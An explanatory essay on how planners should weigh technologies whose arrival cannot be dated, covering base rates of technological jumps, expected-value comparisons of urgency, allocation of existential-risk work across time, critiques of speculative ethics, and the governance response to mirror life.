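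By 2015 inventors had made 63,696 of the 95,703 possible links. The model had predicted 53,533 of these (84%) at some point beforehand. It had stopped predicting 9,131 of them by the time they were made, so those still counted as surprises. Another 7,592 links, about 12% of those made, were complete surprises.

The 84% makes invention look more predictable than it is. At any time, about 20,000 expected links had not yet been made, too many for a planner to do much with. According to *Suspense and surprise in the book of technology*, expected links led to more heavily cited and more valuable patents, especially after a long wait. Surprising links did worse on average but occasionally led to breakthroughs. An unusually large share of the links made by Thomas Edison (78 of 153) and Nikola Tesla (33 of 50) were surprising, so histories of invention that focus on such people will make surprise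 seem more common than it is.

### A base rate for planners

For a measure of performance with a track record, a planner could start with a chance of about 0.1% a year, or 1% a decade, that something will push it more than a century ahead of its trend. The true rate for an ordinary measure is probably lower. But someone who follows 50 measures for ten years has a 39% chance of seeing at least one jump that large if each has a 0.1% chance a year, and a 14% chance if each has a 0.03% chance. These figures assume that the jumps are independent, but one new tool can cause many at once, as the mathematical results of 2026 illustrate.

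A planner can't use this rate to predict when a technology without a prototype will arrive. AI Impacts measured a jump only where there were at least two earlier data points, so a technology with no predecessor could appear in the survey only by breaking a record set by something else, as planes did with ships. To estimate an arrival date, a planner still needs a hazard rate based on comparable efforts, like the ones Davidson used.

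The base rate is more helpful for estimating whether a technology, if it arrives, will leap past what exists. Based on Sempere's figures, a planner could start with a probability between 8% and 24%. They could raise it if physics rules out a weak first version, as it did for the missile, or if few people are working on the problem, and lower it if the technology has many parts that all have to improve. Such adjustments are hard to justify precisely. Sempere raised the figure for AI from about 10% to 30% and admitted having no principled method for doing so.

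### Jumps, surprises and effects

A jump is a sudden change in a measurement, a surprise depends on what particular people expected, and an effect depends on what people do with the technology. Any of the three can occur without the others.

| Event | Jump in the measure | Surprise to specialists | Effect on society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Eastern | About 400 years | No | Small |
| First intercontinental missile | About 500 years | Probably little | Large |
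| Superconductor of 1987 | 140 years | Yes | Modest so far |
| Penicillin as a treatment for syphilis | None of more than ten years | Yes when discovered, less so when widely used | Large |

The Great Eastern never filled its holds and lost money for years before its owners sold it to lay cables. In contrast, penicillin changed medicine without a jump in any measure that Grace examined. American deaths from syphilis were already falling, and they fell fastest shortly before penicillin could have been in wide use. The older treatment worked about as well for patients who took it, but was much more unpleasant. Eli Whitney's cotton gin is equally famous, but American cotton production was growing just as fast before it as after.

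Whether an event counts as a jump can also depend on the measure. The atomic bomb was thousands of years ahead of the previous trend in energy per kilogram, but it was not clearly a cheaper way to cause an explosion. The first Atlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. That was much faster than a ship for a short message, but a letter of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by sea.

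## How much priority an undatable technology should get

How much a planner should spend on any one technology depends mostly on whether preparation would take longer than the warning, and on whether anyone yet knows what to prepare. The seven cases differ widely on both. Knowing how often technology jumps is not enough to set the amount.

| Case | Visible path? | Proof of concept | Warning time | Preparation time | What early work achieved |
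|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear chain reaction | Only after December 1938 | Reactor, 1942 | About six and a half years from fission to the first test | The non-proliferation treaty took effect 25 years after that test | An alert Szilard and early calls for secrecy, but weeks at most in the physics |
| Room-temperature superconductor | Partly, for hydrides under pressure | None at ordinary pressure | Perhaps none before discovery, then years before practical use | Little needed | Theory that guides the search for hydrides |
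| Mathematical conjectures | Rarely | The proof itself | About six weeks for the Riemann hypothesis | Little, except where encryption is at stake | Partial results and methods |
| Molecular manufacturing | Disputed | None | Perhaps ten years, less if AI speeds up the work | 17 years for a comparable treaty | A list of signs to watch, but little on feasibility |
| Codebreaking | Yes for quantum computers, no for mathematical attacks | SIKE broken in 2022 | Years for a quantum computer, about a week of public rumours in 2026 | 10 to 20 years | Replacement standards, already in use |
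| Fusion and brain emulation | Mostly | Fusion energy gain in 2022, no emulation | Decades for fusion, probably years for emulation | Probably shorter than the warning | Sound earliest dates and poor target dates |
| Artificial intelligence | Yes for the current method, no for an unknown one | Yes for the current method | Years for the trend, perhaps none for a new method | Unknown | Safety plans that may not suit a new method |

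The gap between warning time and preparation time is widest for codebreaking, where early work also helped most. Planners knew exactly what they had to protect, even though they were wrong about the likely attacker. Szilard knew much less about how a chain reaction would work, and most of his early experiments led nowhere. The short warning hardly matters for a room-temperature superconductor, because nobody would need to defend against it.

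### More important or more urgent

Two hypothetical technologies could arrive over the next thirty years. Each would do harm H, and ten years of preparation would halve it, but unfinished preparation would do nothing. Technology A will arrive in year 30 with ample warning. Technology B has a hazard rate of 1% a year and gives no warning.

Preparing for A is worth 0.5H, and the planner can start as late as year 20. Preparing for B helps only if B arrives after the work is finished. If the planner starts now, that means years 11 to 30, and the chance of an arrival then is

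(0.99)^10 − (0.99)^30 = 0.904 − 0.740, or about 0.165

so the preparation is worth half of that, or about 0.08H. If the planner starts in five years, it is worth about 0.06H. The delay loses about 0.02H, which is half the harm multiplied by the 4.4% chance that B arrives in years 11 to 15.

A therefore matters about six times as much as B, but B is more urgent, because delaying A by five years loses nothing. Suppose the planner has one team that can prepare for only one technology at a time. Preparing for B first and then A is worth 0.58H in total, compared with 0.54H for the reverse order, because the team would then not finish the work on B until year 20.

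Raising the hazard rate alone never makes B as important as A. Preparation for B is worth most, about 0.19H, when the hazard rate is around 5% a year. At higher rates it is worth less, because B too often arrives before the preparation is ready. B matters more than A only if it does more harm, at least six times as much when the hazard rate is 1% a year.

Now suppose there is only a 10% chance that B is feasible at all. Every figure for B falls to a tenth.

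| Technology | Value of starting now | Value of waiting five years | Lost by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5H | 0.5H | Nothing |
| B, certainly feasible, no warning | 0.082H | 0.060H | 0.022H |
| B, 10% chance of being feasible, no warning | 0.0082H | 0.0060H | 0.0022H |
| B, certainly feasible, ten years' warning | 0.082H | 0.082H | Nothing |

B is still slightly more urgent than A, but a little uncertainty about A reverses the order. If there is even a 1% chance that A will arrive unannounced in years 11 to 15, delaying work on A by five years loses 0.005H, more than twice the loss from the same delay on B. Preparing for B also becomes harder to justify. If preparation costs $1 billion, it is worthwhile only if B could cause about $120 billion of harm, compared with $12 billion if B is certainly feasible and $2 billion for A.

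Warning time changes the answer more abruptly. With ten years' clear warning, the planner can wait for the signal and lose nothing, so B is no more urgent than A. Five years' warning would be useless if unfinished preparation did nothing. But if half the work cut the harm by a quarter, the planner could wait for the signal and still get half the benefit, so starting now would add about 0.04H instead of 0.08H. Mosca's inequality is the same comparison applied to encryption.

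### Fewer helpers if it comes early

The example assumes that only the planner will ever work on either technology, but others usually join as a threat gets closer. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) included this effect in a model of work on existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. He compared extra AI safety work for a scenario where human-level AI arrives within 20 years ("soon") with work for one where it arrives in 20 to 70 years ("later").

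His model starts from ignorance about how hard the problem is. If nobody knows whether it needs ten years of one researcher's time or ten thousand, each doubling of the total effort adds about the same chance of success. Going from 10 researcher-years to 20 helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so one extra year is worth a hundred times as much at the lower total. If AI comes soon, there is less time to work on the problem and fewer people will have joined, so each person's contribution counts for more. The comparison is

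value of work on "soon" / value of work on "later" = (pS / pL) × (nS / nL) × (rL / rS)

where p is the probability of each case, n is how well aimed today's work would be, and r is the total work the problem will have received by the time it needs solving. Cotton-Barratt collected guesses from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The median guesses were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. Extra work on the less likely case was therefore worth about three times as much.

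A second version assumes that work attracts more work, so that a 1% increase in the total work done so far remains a 1% increase as the field grows. The date then doesn't matter, and the comparison depends only on the probabilities and how much work each case has already received. The medians give 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which slightly favours the later case. Cotton-Barratt thinks the truth lies between the two versions.

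These numbers are very soft. The lowest guess for every term in the first version gives 0.12, and the highest gives 153. The direction of the argument is more reliable than the size: uncertain dates, diminishing returns and late-arriving helpers all favour work on what might come early. The probabilities have also changed since 2015. By 2023 the Metaculus forecast for general AI was 2033, inside Cotton-Barratt's "soon" period. With equal probabilities and his other medians, the two versions give 15 and 3, and both favour the early case. (The amount of work on each case has changed too, so these are not current estimates.)

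The same threat can require different work depending on when it arrives. EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation* gives the example of climate change, where very large harm within ten years would probably come from unforeseen feedbacks rather than gradual warming. It recommends a mix of work aimed at different possible arrival dates.

Cotton-Barratt also explains why people might neglect early cases even if they accepted the model. Someone who spends twenty years preparing for an event with a 1% chance will probably seem to have wasted that time, and in hindsight the 1% will look more like zero. In the discussion under *Report—Allocating risk mitigation across time*, he suggests designing ways to contain an AI and collecting data on human values. He says all of this might turn out to be useless and still have been worth trying.

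### What to do early and what to leave until later

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Toby Ord considers when different kinds of work are best done. His main reason for delay is what he calls nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell how likely it is or what would help. A researcher who starts early may choose the wrong threat or the wrong approach, or do something that others would have done anyway. Ord thinks specific research done decades ahead could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

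Other work gains from an early start. Correcting a bad plan helps more the sooner it happens, and early training is useful for more years. An hour spent recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to be done in sequence, like building the floors of a skyscraper. Ord was least sure how much this last point mattered, because his business examples suggested head starts of only a couple of years. He advised spending the following decade mostly on planning, skills and growth, and leaving most direct research for later. He based this on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for human-level AI was 2040.

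A government's early work might mean training a few specialists, giving an agency the legal power to act quickly and agreeing on which signs would trigger a response. The government can wait to write detailed rules for machines that nobody has designed yet.

The cases partly support Ord. Szilard's specific guesses failed, while his more general plan to test every element would have reached uranium. But the new encryption standards came from specific, direct work done early, and they still proved useful.

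If early work is only a tenth as effective as later work, the value of preparing for B falls from 0.08H to 0.008H, and to 0.0008H if B also has only a 10% chance of being feasible. A $1 billion programme would then be justified only if the harm were at least about $1.2 trillion. This is a serious objection to large early programmes. But Ord's discount compares early work with better-aimed later work, and a technology that arrives without warning may leave no chance to do the later work, so the discount applies only partly to B, though it applies fully to A.

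### The case for neglect

People can imagine endless technologies, such as antigravity, machines that read thoughts, and pills that stop ageing. Nobody can predict when any of them will arrive, and few of them can be proved impossible. A planner who prepared for everything that might arrive next year would need thousands of programmes and would run all of them badly.

Expected-value arithmetic can make this worse, because anyone willing to name a large enough harm could win any budget dispute. A one-in-a-million chance of $100 trillion in harm has an expected cost of $100 million. If a critic lowers the estimated chance to one in a billion, an advocate can restore the $100 million by counting a thousand times as much harm, perhaps by including future generations. Philosophers call the extreme version Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises an astronomical reward for your wallet and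 you hand it over because you can't show that the chance of a reward is exactly zero.

In *If and Then*, a critique of the ethics of nanotechnology, Nordmann (2007) describes how speculation of this kind comes to be taken seriously. Writers begin a sentence by supposing that something were possible, and end it by treating that thing as on its way and demanding a response. For instance, they argue that if people could extend life indefinitely, opposing the research would amount to letting people die. Sceptics then have to justify not preparing. Nordmann also complains that people confuse what the laws of nature allow with what anyone can build.

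Nordmann argues that concern is a scarce resource, and that people who devote it to incredible futures have less for the present. In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) observe that ethicists were debating the privacy of thoughts that machines might one day read, while giving little attention to deep-brain stimulation, an existing treatment for Parkinson's disease that can also alter a patient's mood and even personality. The most visionary promoters of nanotechnology were the first to call for ethical debate about it, because the debate made their predictions look more credible.

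Scientific American's *Premature Freak-Outs about Techno-Enhancement* makes a similar complaint. It uses the historian David Brock's phrase "wishful worries" for problems it would be nice to have. In 1993 the psychiatrist Peter Kramer worried that drugs like Prozac might make healthy people so happy that they were no longer fully human. The drugs turned out to be no better than older antidepressants. Brock contrasts such worries with "actual agonies" such as collapsing ecosystems and growing inequality.

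Early attention to a dangerous technology may even make it arrive sooner. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) suggests that early warnings about AI inspired several power-oriented people to found what became the leading AI companies. If so, the warnings may have shortened the time available to prepare.

### Which candidates deserve a place

The argument about limited attention is sound, but incredulity is a poor way to decide what gets that attention. Nordmann's examples in 2007 included both molecular manufacturing and human-level machine intelligence by 2050. Nearly twenty years later, nobody has a nanofactory, but AI systems have achieved gold-medal-level scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so incredulity about machine intelligence now looks much worse than incredulity about molecular manufacturing. Nordmann also criticised a workshop for extrapolating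 that brain implants might let paralysed people communicate at nearly the speed of speech by 2020. In 2023 two research groups reported implants that produced 62 and 78 words a minute, up to about half the speed of ordinary conversation, so the forecast was too early but not absurd.

Technical knowledge doesn't reliably improve this kind of intuition. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, the American military's chief of staff in 1945, said the atomic bomb "will never go off". Leahy had taught physics and chemistry and knew a lot about explosives.

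It is also unclear how far speculative worry displaces other work. Nordmann and Rip give examples of neglected subjects but do not show that the people debating mind-reading would otherwise have studied them. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* argues that speculation can raise questions nobody would otherwise ask. Even Scientific American concedes that if we wait until we know whether a technology is feasible, it might be too late to control it. The critics' better lesson is Nordmann and Rip's call for "reality checks", because hardly anyone has to answer for the promises and warnings they make.

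How much priority an undatable technology should get depends partly on whether there is evidence today that it is possible. Brains exist, so a machine that learns as efficiently as a brain is a serious candidate. Antigravity is not, because there is no similar evidence for it. Priority also depends on whether preparation would take longer than the likely warning, and on whether anyone can name a task that would help now and that people couldn't do just as well later. Hanson's challenge about the year 1000 is a good test of this last condition, since nobody then could have written anything useful about nuclear war.

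To guard against Pascal's mugging, a planner can fix the probability before discussing the size of the harm, then check whether the case still holds at a lower figure that an informed sceptic would accept. The case for paying nanotechnology researchers became far weaker at the sceptic's figure of one in 10,000. This test can lead a planner to dismiss a real danger whose probability is very low. But at such probabilities a planner usually can't tell whether the work would reduce the danger or increase it, so the arithmetic is a poor guide anyway.

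### Staying able to change course

Planners who act early on a new technology don't know what to change, but if they wait to find out, the technology becomes entrenched. The British scholar David Collingridge described this trade-off, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He recommended putting less effort into predicting a technology's effects and more into keeping decisions easy to reverse.

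A technology that develops gradually passes through a middle period when people know something about its effects and can still change it. A sudden jump may shorten or remove that period. The Collingridge dilemma therefore supports early work that doesn't require much foresight, namely watching for signs and making preparations that would help against many threats.

Technology B has a 10% chance of being feasible, would do $100 billion of harm and would cost $1 billion to prepare for. Preparing now would save an expected $820 million, which is less than it costs. Suppose there is an even chance that B would give a sign ten years ahead, which only a specialist would notice. Employing one at $200,000 a year would cost $6 million over thirty years. Acting on the sign would save an expected $410 million. Even if there were ten false alarms for every real sign, and the planner spent the full $1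 billion each time, the expected cost would be about $100 million, including the specialist's pay. Watching for the sign is therefore worthwhile even though preparing now is not, because the planner will probably never have to pay for the preparation.

Open Philanthropy's decision to wait on molecular manufacturing relied on having someone watch for signs of progress. Watching is useless if the technology gives no sign at all. Broad scans can find candidates that a specialist would miss. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Horizon Scanning 2026* (2026), for example, drew on 192 scientists and technologists. But someone still has to follow each serious candidate that a scan finds.

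General preparation partly answers the objection that there are too many technologies to prepare for. If 1,000 imaginable technologies each have an independent 0.01% chance of arriving in a given year, there is about a 10% chance that at least one will arrive that year. Preparing for each one separately would be hopeless, but a measure that cuts the harm from any of ten equally likely and equally harmful technologies by 10% does twice as much good as one that halves the harm from a single technology. Systems whose ciphers can be swapped, for example, help against both quantum computers and mathematical attacks. An emergency fund and laboratories ready to test a surprising claim would help in many fields. Ord makes a similar point about money, trained people and political influence, which planners can redirect once they know what the problem is.

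### Mirror life, a warning before any proof of concept

Biologists recently acted on a technology before a proof of concept existed. Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things use almost entirely one form of each. A mirror organism would be a living cell made from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, warned in *Science* against creating one. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, which could then spread and cause fatal infections in many species. Some of the scientists had previously worked towards making such organisms. Two of them, writing for Think Global Health, estimate that the technology is 10 to 30 years away and say that, as far as they know, all research with that goal has stopped.

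The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts this with nuclear weapons, where it says experts raised the alarm only once the technology was in use. That is true of the public campaigns after 1945, but Szilard was already worrying about bombs in 1934. A better contrast is that Szilard's colleagues had strong reasons to publish and, once war came, to build the weapon. Mirror organisms seem to offer few benefits that would offset the risk, so most scientists lose little by leaving them alone.

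Institutions responded quickly by the usual standards:

| Date | Response |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | British experts discuss how to separate research on mirror molecules from research on mirror cells |
| February 2025 | Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers sign a statement against creating mirror life unless research shows it would be safe |
| March 2026 | A brief from the UN's scientific advisers recommends a global forum on how to govern the research |
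| July 2026 | The United States bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms |
| September 2026 | Scientists meet in Singapore to develop recommendations |

The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a worldwide moratorium, but that no binding global ban exists. The American policy, from the health department's emergency-preparedness office (ASPR, 2026), covers only federally funded work. CITI Program, which trains researchers in the rules, notes that stopping all privately funded work would require further legislation.

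The hardest question is where research should stop. The United Nations University (UNU) brief calls the risks of mirror molecules low and those of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high". Mirror molecules are useful because the body breaks them down slowly, and more than 20 approved medicines contain at least one mirror-form amino acid. The UK government's *Mirror life* therefore calls for a clear distinction between components and anything that can reproduce. But some components are also steps towards an organism. WHO (2026) reports that some scientists would draw the line at mirror ribosomes, while others have proposed a series of points at which researchers must stop and think. A reply in Issues in Science and Technology's *A Firebreak for Mirror Life* accepts that such points would work for legitimate researchers but objects that the proposal gives too little attention to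 people who intend to cause harm.

Waiting for a first success would be especially risky with mirror life. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that containment might be impossible once the first organism exists, and that there are few reliable signs beforehand. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* nevertheless describes a project to map the technical steps. These are compatible if observers can see the steps but can't infer anyone's purpose from them, because researchers also take them for harmless reasons. Kalra and colleagues recommend starting measures that take a long time, such as laws and treaties, at once and in parallel, and working openly with China instead of treating the subject as a race.

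Mirror life passes the checks for a serious candidate better than most. The scientists based their warning largely on existing experiments, which is the kind of present evidence Nordmann asks for, and they can name something useful to do now. They may still be wrong about the danger, and nobody can fully test their claims without making the organism. If they are wrong, holding back would mean giving up a scientific achievement and perhaps a cheaper way to produce some medicines. But there is little time to spare if they are right, because talks that started in 2027 and took as long as those on chemical weapons would produce a treaty in 2044, in the middle of the period when the scientists think someone could make the organism.
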